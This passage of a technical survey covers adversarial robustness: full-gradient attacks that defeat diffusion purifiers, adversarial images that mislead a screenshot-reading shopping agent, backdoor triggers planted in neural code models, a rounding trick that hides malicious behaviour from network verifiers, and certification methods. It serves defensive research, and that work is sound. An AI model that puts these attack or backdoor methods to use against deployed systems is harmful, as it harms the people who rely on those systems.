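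The noise doesn't have to hide the perturbation completely, because the denoising steps also pull the image towards natural patterns. That helps only if the perturbation differs from the natural patterns the denoiser has learned. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images suggests that many perturbations consist of patterns that natural images also contain, so the denoiser may keep them.

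Too much noise can change the class. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data that cluster around 1 and −1. If the denoiser returns each noisy value to the nearer cluster, a value that started at 1 ends up in the wrong cluster about 2 per cent of the time with σ = 0.5, 16 per cent with σ = 1 and 31 per cent with σ = 2. Nie and colleagues had proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class.

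### How DiffPure's reported robustness fell

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, and with DiffPure the calculation has to pass through every denoising step. Standard software keeps the intermediate results of each step in memory, which soon runs out. Nie and colleagues instead estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which needs little memory but is only approximate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64 per cent under this attack.

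Lee and Kim (2023) broke DiffPure with stronger attacks and proposed a purifier that adds noise gradually over several runs. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, not with one designed for the new purifier. DiffAttack (2023) reportedly cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88 per cent.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their program saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the gradients together. This takes about twice as long as the standard calculation, but memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. At each attack step, they averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications.

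They also changed the scoring. Because purification is random, the classifier may get an image wrong on one run and right on the next, so they saved each adversarial image and averaged the classifier's output over 50 fresh purifications. With this scoring, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57 per cent against their rerun of DiffAttack, well above the figure first published for that attack, and 42.75 per cent against their own attack. The table compares DiffPure's first published robust accuracies with the new ones, in per cent.

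| Images and classifier | Budget | First report | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64 | 42.75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93 | 22 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39 | 34 |

Du and colleagues used 510 images from CIFAR-10 but only 100 from ImageNet, so each ImageNet result could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The fall on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be due to chance.

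The simplest attack on a purifier treats it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. This shortcut hardly works here, leaving DiffPure with 86 per cent accuracy. Another purifier makes 1,500 small random moves towards more probable images, and a version of it scored 49.8 per cent against the shortcut but 6.08 per cent against the full gradient. Testing with the shortcut alone would have made both purifiers look like good defences.

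An even stronger attacker would know the random numbers that the purifier is about to use. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which random purifiers lost most of their remaining robustness against such an attacker. This attacker is less realistic, since a defender can draw fresh random numbers in secret, but the result suggests that much of the protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty rather than from removing the perturbation. Hoang and colleagues' own purifier uses no fresh randomness, so it avoids this problem.

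Newer diffusion purifiers try to use more noise without losing the image's content. Nguyen and colleagues add a correction that keeps the purified image within a set range of distances from the received one. They report 44.23 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack. Their method uses 29 steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and takes 1.08 seconds per image, against 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for the eight-run version of Lee and Kim's purifier. But AutoAttack is a weak test of randomised defences, and DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet was also above 40 per cent at first.

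### One attack against many purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender gains anything by keeping the choice of purifier secret. They ran PGD through one diffusion purifier, averaging over its randomness, and tried the resulting images on other purifiers that used filtering, compression or diffusion. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average attack success rate was 80.4 per cent, although the attacker had neither queried those purifiers nor seen their gradients. Switching between purifiers at random would therefore add little protection.

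All the purifiers in this test fed the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so the figure would probably be lower against a completely unknown system. Wang and colleagues also compared the defences using "adversarial sensitivity maps" and found that defences of the same family are sensitive to attack in similar ways. This fits the high transfer rate, because a perturbation that gets past one purifier then has a good chance of getting past another.

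Most of these tests use small or standard-sized photographs of single objects. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that read screenshots. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable. The table gives the percentage of 60 attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

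| Purifier | Attack unaware of purifier | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, four steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion, four steps, more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The extra noise raised the loss of accuracy on clean pages from 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. The adaptive attack averaged over only two random draws per step, whereas Du and colleagues used 20, so the diffusion purifiers would probably do worse against an attack that used more draws. Lin and colleagues describe these results as upper bounds.

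They also found that shrinking an image before purifying it can make text unreadable, a problem that tests on small photographs would miss. Diffusion purifiers often shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which reduced accuracy on clean images by 35.7 percentage points for questions about text in photographs. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced accuracy by only 4.0 points.

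According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks either of the two main diffusion-based purifiers for written text. The lack of such an attack is weak evidence that they are robust, because DiffPure's first results also looked good before anyone attacked it properly.

### An exact canonical form for code

For renaming attacks on code, the defender can do something that no image purifier can. A normaliser can map every renamed version of a program to exactly the same text. It reads the program from top to bottom and replaces the first variable that the attacker could rename with v1 wherever it occurs, the next with v2, and so on. Applied to the FFmpeg function that fooled CodeBERT, it gives:

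```c
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int v1, int v2)
{
    FFTContext *v3 = av_malloc(sizeof(*v3));
    if (v3 && ff_fft_init(v3, v1, v2))
        av_freep(&v3);
    return v3;
}
```

The attacked version, with mp3 and CPUArchState as its parameters, gives exactly the same text.

To prove that this always works, let N be the normaliser and let x′ be any valid renaming of a program x. A valid renaming changes all occurrences of a variable together, never makes a name refer to a different variable, and alters nothing else.

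1. Apart from the names of the renameable variables, x and x′ have the same token at every position.
2. Two positions refer to the same variable in x exactly when they do so in x′.
3. The k-th new variable therefore first appears at the same position in both programs, and N writes the same placeholder at all of its occurrences.
4. So N(x′) = N(x), and any classifier f that always gives the same answer to the same text satisfies f(N(x′)) = f(N(x)).

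(If a placeholder such as v1 is already the name of something that the attacker can't rename, N skips it. It skips the same ones in x and x′.)

This normalisation certifies that the classifier's answer stays the same under any number of renamings, and it requires only one run of the classifier. The answer may still be wrong, however. The system's robust accuracy against renaming equals its clean accuracy on normalised programs.

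Images have no useful equivalent. Suppose a purifier returned the same output for any two images within 8/255 of each other. 32 steps of at most 8/255 per value are enough to turn any image into any other, since 32 × 8 is more than 255. Each step would leave the output unchanged, so images of a panda, a gibbon and a blank page would all produce the same output. Renaming doesn't cause this problem, because a chain of renamings never changes a program's structure.

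### What normalisation gives up

Names carry a good deal of information about what code is for, and removing them lowers clean accuracy. Any classifier that gives the same answer under every renaming loses this information. The normalised program N(x) is itself a renaming of x, so such a classifier must give x and N(x) the same label and can use only what is left in the normalised text.

The guarantee is also limited to renaming. If the attacker declares an unused variable at the top of a function, it becomes v1 and every other placeholder shifts by one. The defender can delete unused variables first, and can also strip comments, standardise the layout and turn every for loop into a while loop. Each addition covers one more kind of edit if the normaliser handles every case correctly.

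No list of additions can make a normaliser cover every equivalent program. Suppose a normaliser N always preserved behaviour and gave two programs the same text whenever they behaved alike. For any program P and fixed input, let Q be a program that runs P on that input and then returns 1, and let L be a program that loops for ever. Q behaves like L exactly when P never stops, so we could tell whether P stops by comparing N(Q) with N(L). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. In practice, normalisers are limited sooner by how many edits the defender has thought of.

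Work on poisoned training data, where an attacker plants examples so that the model later responds to a hidden trigger in the code, shows how much this matters. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) note that canonical renaming stops triggers made of unusual names, and that static analysis can remove dead code. They therefore used rare but legitimate styles as triggers, such as i+=1 for i++. Having a language model rewrite the code in a standard style disrupted 63.45 per cent of these triggers on average, compared with more than 97 per cent of inserted ones. Converting all the code to a single style could work, but they considered it impractical.

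### Repairing suspicious names

CodeDenoise keeps the original names unless something seems wrong. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) introduced it in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, mainly to correct a classifier's ordinary mistakes without retraining it. The method has three stages.

1. It makes as many copies of the program as there are identifiers, renames one identifier at random in each copy, and classifies them all. If the most common label differs from the label of the original, it treats that label as suspect.
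2. It ranks the identifiers by the attention that the classifier pays to them, averaged over the network's layers. If an identifier occurs several times, its highest value counts.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, it hides an identifier and asks a version of CodeBERT to suggest a replacement. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned this version only on programs that the classifier labels correctly. If the new name changes the label, CodeDenoise returns the new label and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the name if it lowers the classifier's confidence, and moves on.

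Across 18 classifiers, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91 per cent of the mistakes on ordinary programs and spoiled 0.09 per cent of the correct answers, taking about half a second per program. Without its first stage, it spoiled 13.32 per cent of the correct answers in defect prediction, because changing the most influential name often changes a correct label too.

In a small test on three defect classifiers, CodeDenoise flagged 90.59 per cent of the adversarial programs made with the renaming attack ALERT, and repaired 56.17 per cent of them. At least 44 per cent of the attacks still worked. The high detection rate may not hold against an attacker who knows the method. ALERT stops as soon as the label changes, so its programs probably lie close to the classifier's boundary, where one more random renaming easily changes the label back. An attacker could keep renaming identifiers until the wrong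 label survives most random renamings, much as Carlini and Wagner's image attack can be set to require a margin. For a function with six identifiers, checking a candidate would take seven runs of the classifier instead of one. Tian and colleagues did not report testing CodeDenoise against such an attacker.

### Rewriting code with a language model

A language model can judge and replace all the names in a program together. EP-Shield, which Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, uses a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on GPT-4's judgements of about 50,000 adversarial programs and GPT-4's repairs of about 46,000. The model scores how natural a program's names are, from 1 to 5, and rewrites them if the score is low.

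GPT-4 gave ALERT's programs an average of 1.94, whereas human raters in the original ALERT study gave them 3.95. One likely reason is that GPT-4, unlike a deployed defence, was given the original program beside the altered one, which makes a poor substitute much easier to spot.

With CodeBERT as the classifier, rewriting restored the correct answer for 98.8 per cent of adversarial programs in clone detection and 95.9 per cent in vulnerability detection. Against a renaming attack not seen in training, its success rates were 87 to 99.5 per cent across three classifiers. In authorship attribution, the rates were only 69 to 77 per cent, perhaps because conventional names hide the author's habits as well as the attacker's changes. At a threshold of 2, the model wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of clean programs in vulnerability detection and 9.5 per cent in code summarisation. A false alarm does less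 harm here than in a pure detector, since the system still classifies the program after rewriting it.

All these attacks targeted the undefended classifiers. An adaptive attacker would run the rewriter on every candidate program and keep the names that still fool the classifier after rewriting. Mu and colleagues estimate that ALERT needs more than 2,000 queries per program, which would cost about $18 if each query included a call to the version of GPT-4 they used. That price might deter a casual attacker, but an attacker with a copy of the smaller model would pay far less.

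A free rewrite is also risky because the model may change more than the names. If it replaced av_malloc with av_mallocz in the FFmpeg function, it would fix the bug in the copy that the classifier reads. The classifier could then correctly label that copy clean while the defective original went into the product. In a safer design, which CodeDenoise uses, the model suggests names and an ordinary program substitutes them.

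The proof for canonical renaming suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A defender could normalise the program first, have a language model suggest meaningful names for v1, v2 and v3, and then classify the result. As long as the model suggests the same names for the same normalised text, no renaming by the attacker can affect the classification, because the model never receives the attacker's names. The classifier would get back some of the information that normalisation removes, but only what the model can infer from the rest of the code. From a function that multiplies v1 by v2, for example, the model could not infer whether the programmer was computing an area or a total cost.

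## Proving robustness by analysing the network

Network verification looks for a certificate by analysing the classifier itself. For a given input x, the query is whether the correct class keeps the highest score under every change within the budget. If c is the correct class and z_k(x′) is the logit of class k on the altered input x′, the verifier has to show that

z_c(x′) − z_k(x′) > 0 for every wrong class k and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

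With ten classes there are nine such margins. A lower bound above zero on each is enough for a certificate, so the verifier doesn't have to compute the exact minimums.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. By this definition, running PGD and declaring the network robust whenever the attack fails is a complete method, because PGD can't find adversarial examples that don't exist. But the method is unsound, because PGD can miss adversarial examples, so its result can't serve as a certificate of robustness.

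### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers were built for networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it then passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, which it replaces with zero. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let y be the margin between the correct class and the only other class. At the input (1, 0.5), y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the network classifies the input correctly. The verifier must decide whether y stays positive when an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε.

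This would be easy if we knew which ReLUs were active, because the network would then be a linear function. With both active, y = 2x₂, and with only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones, and all the methods below avoid checking them one by one.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It searches for a violation, here an input within the budget with y ≤ 0. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. It first repairs variables that are outside their bounds, then ReLU pairs that don't match, and repeats. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a given ReLU active and one with it inactive, only after repairing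 that ReLU's pair five times.

With ε = 0.3, x₁ runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.9, so the first ReLU is always active and needs no split. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second ReLU can be active or inactive. If it is active, y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum of y is therefore 0.4, which is above 0, so the input has a certificate.

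Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Checking every combination of ReLU states could mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but in practice, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. The running time still grew steeply with the budget. Around one test point, Reluplex proved robustness at a budget of 0.01 in six seconds but needed about four hours at 0.1.

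### Why the problem is NP-complete

The proof by Katz and colleagues turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add up the results. Its output can reach n exactly when all the clauses can hold together, so a fast verifier for every network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. The problem is no harder than that, because anyone can check a proposed violation by running the network on it.

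A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the proof has to exclude these. The expression that Katz and colleagues give doesn't work as printed, because it equals zero at 0.5, so their constraint allows that value. One can instead use x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and require its sum over all the inputs to be zero.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method tracks only the range of each neuron. If each input xᵢ has midpoint mᵢ and half-width rᵢ, the weighted sum w·x + b has midpoint w·m + b and half-width

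|w₁|·r₁ + |w₂|·r₂ + …

The verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting range to get the range of the neuron's output, then continues to the next layer. This takes little more work than running the network twice.

With ε = 0.1, the first ReLU's output lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second's between 0.3 and 0.7. So y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which is a certificate. With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The network is still robust at this budget, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. The 0.9 requires x₁ to be 0.7, while the 1.1 requires x₁ to be 1.3, and no single input has both values. This is called the dependency problem. It gets worse with depth, because later layers start from ranges that are already too wide.

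### Linear relaxation

CROWN, published in 2018, reduces the problem by keeping formulas in terms of the inputs instead of bare ranges. A ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 isn't linear, but one can enclose it between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With ε = 0.3, the second ReLU has l = −0.1 and u = 1.1, so its output is at most 0.917 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Since the network subtracts this output, the upper line is the one that matters:

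y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.917 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) ≈ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092.

Now x₁ has almost cancelled. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.35, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. This bound is a certificate, and it is close to the true minimum of 0.4. In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

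### Branch-and-bound

At a larger budget even this bound fails. With ε = 0.45 it gives −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.1. Branch-and-bound then combines it with Reluplex's idea of splitting:

1. Compute a lower bound on y. If it is positive, stop, because the property holds.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could be active or inactive and split the problem into those two cases.
3. Compute a bound for each case, discard the cases where it is positive, and split the rest again.
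4. Meanwhile, run attacks. If one succeeds, stop, because the property is false.

Here one split is enough. In the inactive case y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6, and in the active case y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. The verifier needs to use these formulas because plain intervals would not cancel x₁, and would still give a lower bound of 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8 in the active case.

| Budget ε | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
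|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

The network is not robust at 0.6, because an attacker can move the input to (1, −0.1), where y = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a hard query may take impractically long. But the cases are independent enough for a graphics processor to handle thousands at once, which is a large part of why branch-and-bound overtook Reluplex. The method also gives useful bounds before it finishes. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe "anytime" guarantees, in which a lower and an upper bound approach each other as the computation runs. In branch-and-bound, the lower bound comes from the proof and the upper bound from the best attack found so far.

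### Training a network to be verifiable

When a large network has been trained in the ordinary way, the verifier computes loose bounds for it and leaves many ReLUs uncertain. Certified training therefore trains the network to have tight bounds. Each training step computes interval bounds for the logits over all perturbations within the budget. It then calculates the loss for the worst case, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. Lowering this loss both improves the classifier's worst case and tightens the bounds.

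In the small example, a network that computes ReLU(2x₂) classifies almost identically to the original near this input but is far easier to verify. The two networks give the same output wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, but with ε = 0.3 the new network's interval bound is 0.4, while the original's is −0.2.

The best recent figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The networks have seven layers and were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss on adversarial examples with the loss from interval bounds. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. All figures are percentages of the test images.

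| Images, budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

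Networks given certified training at 8/255 label only 57 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94 per cent for an ordinary network. Their certified accuracy is also well below the 47 per cent that adversarial training kept under attack in the 2018 re-evaluation, although adversarial training offers no proof of robustness.

The timeouts make the two networks at 2/255 hard to compare. If every image that timed out were robust, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62 per cent and the wide network's 74.61. So the wide network may well be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks also used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

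Progress at the larger budgets seems to have slowed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, tuning each one systematically. Old methods such as plain interval training did much better than in their published results, and some are still among the best available. The paper concludes that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of giving verifiers more time to certify a few extra images.

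### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and 13 tools took part. The table shows the top six and their places in 2025, which come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

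| Tool | Score, 2026 | Queries settled | Answers marked wrong | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | new |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |

Two people at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, by having Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

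Verification tools have improved considerably on the aircraft networks. The competition includes 186 queries about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes each, and the top three tools settled all of them, including five on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017.

### Limits of scale

Results are less encouraging for image classifiers in general use. The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers, three attention heads each and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas ordinary vision transformers have tens of millions. Their designers also replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. Even so, with a budget of only 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 test queries and neither proved nor disproved it for the other 77.

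The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the attacker's budget, and on how much error builds up on the way to the output. The number of parameters is only a rough guide. α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries let the attacker change just a few pixels. A small network with a large budget can be harder to verify than a large network with a small one. For large networks with realistic budgets, researchers usually accept certificates that hold only with high probability, which they get by taking a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

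A certificate covers only one input. Certifying 66 per cent of a test set therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the network will be robust on similar images, but proving robustness for a new image requires running the verifier on it too. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only for small networks.

### Wrong proofs

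A verifier is a complicated program that can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked 1,135 answers as wrong, counting both false claims and counterexamples that were missing or failed their check. One unfinished tool, Agate, gave 955 of them, and its developer partly blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The totals don't separate cases where a tool garbled a genuine counterexample from cases where it certified a vulnerable network, which is more harmful.

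Testers can catch false proofs only when they know the right answer, so two of the benchmarks were built with known answers. One turns 3-SAT problems into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right, while a deliberately simple baseline got 14 wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples planted so that PGD is unlikely to find them. The simple baseline, which relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Eight of NeuralSAT's answers on SoundnessBench were marked wrong, and α,β-CROWN's only answer marked wrong was also on this benchmark.

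Nobody knows the right answers for the vision transformer queries. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner. It may have a better method for transformers, but its perfect score needs an independent check. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require every claimed proof in a form that a separate program can check.

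### The proof and the running network

A correct proof can also fail to apply to the network in use, because verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together.

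Szász and colleagues hid malicious behaviour in a digit classifier by adding neurons that compute sums of this kind and switch the network's predictions when the result changes. On the same graphics processor, one of their networks labelled 98.11 per cent of digits correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed at least one of the hidden behaviours.

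This attack requires a malicious supplier who builds the network, so it is most serious for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. In an honestly trained network, rounding normally moves the logits only slightly, and a defender could allow for that by requiring a margin somewhat above zero. Szász and colleagues suggest that if the deployed network always adds in the same order, the verifier can avoid the problem by reproducing that order and its rounding exactly.

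Rounding caused trouble in the competition as well. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the rules of a query, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would be right. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

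### From sentences to boxes

The most basic weakness of a certificate is that it covers only the changes in its specification. A proof for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover rotations of the picture. For images, the specification at least includes every change of the stated kind. Such a specification is difficult to write for text and code, because the permitted edits are separate points and verifiers need a continuous region.

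safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark by Marco Casadio and colleagues, is the nearest thing the competition has to a source-code classifier. It has two small classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other works on medical questions. For each relevant sentence, Casadio and colleagues generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant into an embedding, which here is a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these embeddings, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

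The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so the queries are easy by current standards. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080. They proved 418 of the boxes safe and found a wrongly classified point in each of the other 662. This was in spite of training that had used PGD to search such boxes for errors. (Some tools struggled. NeuralSAT had 86 answers marked wrong here, most of its total.)

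Neither result applies directly to real sentences. A wrongly classified point in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence, so counting all 662 failures overstates the danger. Relying on the 418 proofs understates it, because the box contains the variants that someone generated, and an attacker can write others.

A rough calculation shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the box comes from 20 random variants, and a new variant comes from the same source. Each of its 30 numbers falls outside the box only if it is the smallest or largest of the 21 values, which has probability 2/21, so it falls inside with probability 19/21, or about 90 per cent. If the 30 numbers vary independently, the chance that all of them fall inside is (19/21)³⁰, or about 5 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 1,170 variants. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, which raises the chance,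 but an attacker can search for an edit that lands outside instead of choosing one at random.

### Boxes for code

For renaming, a defender can avoid sampling by listing every permitted name and putting a box around the vectors of all 10,000 candidates. A certificate for that box would cover every renaming of the variable to a listed name. But the vectors are scattered, so the box is enormous, and bounds computed from it would probably be too loose to prove anything.

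Renaming a variable also raises the dependency problem. If the variable appears five times, the verifier treats each occurrence as a separate box, so its worst case may combine a different name at each position, which no valid renaming does. The interval bound in the small example was −0.2 for the same reason, because x₁ took two values at once. The box also needs a fixed number of positions, but a long name may split into several tokens and shift everything after it, and a rewritten loop has the same problem.

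Replacing names with canonical placeholders already guarantees that renaming can't change a classifier's prediction. Analysing the network with boxes is therefore worthwhile only if the classifier needs the original names or the attacker can make edits that the normaliser doesn't handle.

### Certified training against string transformations

In 2020 and 2021, Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni developed a method that covers edits that change a text's length. The user describes the attacker's possible edits as rules in a small programming language. Each rule has a pattern, a replacement, and a limit on how often the attacker may apply it, such as "replace a word with a synonym, at most twice" or "duplicate a word, at most once". For code, one rule might turn i++ into i += 1.

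Such rules quickly produce too many texts to check one at a time. If a rule fits in 20 places and the attacker may use it at most twice, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible results. Three such rules that don't interfere with each other give 211³, or about 9.4 million.

Their 2021 work makes this manageable for LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each token to the next. Many edited texts share the same beginning, so the verifier can process them together. In outline, it keeps one box of possible states for each combination of position in the text and tally of rules used so far. At the next token, it works out the possible next states if the attacker leaves the token alone and if he applies a rule, and draws a box around each set. With three rules and a limit of two uses each, there are 27 tallies, so a 200-token text needs about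 5,400 boxes instead of millions of runs.

Unlike the sampled boxes in safeNLP, the final boxes cover every text that the rules can produce, including those nobody has generated. Certified training then computes the worst-case loss over these boxes and adjusts the network to lower it, as it does for images.

Applying this to source-code classifiers would take more work. A rule that replaces text at one place at a time treats each occurrence of a variable separately. If the rule could be used only twice, it couldn't rename a variable that appears five times. If it could be used five times, it would also allow partial renamings that don't compile, and the verifier would have to prove that the classifier labels those correctly too. A rule written for a syntax tree could rename all the occurrences together, but the verifier would then have to keep track of the chosen name. CodeBERT and similar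 models are transformers, in which every token can influence every other, so a verifier can't summarise everything read so far in a single state. They also have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers that the 2026 verifiers could only partly handle.

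## Proving robustness by voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify networks far too large for deterministic verifiers because it doesn't analyse the network's internals. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the label chosen by this vote, so the deployed system has to use the same voting procedure.

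The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed value lies less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

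### Why the vote is stable

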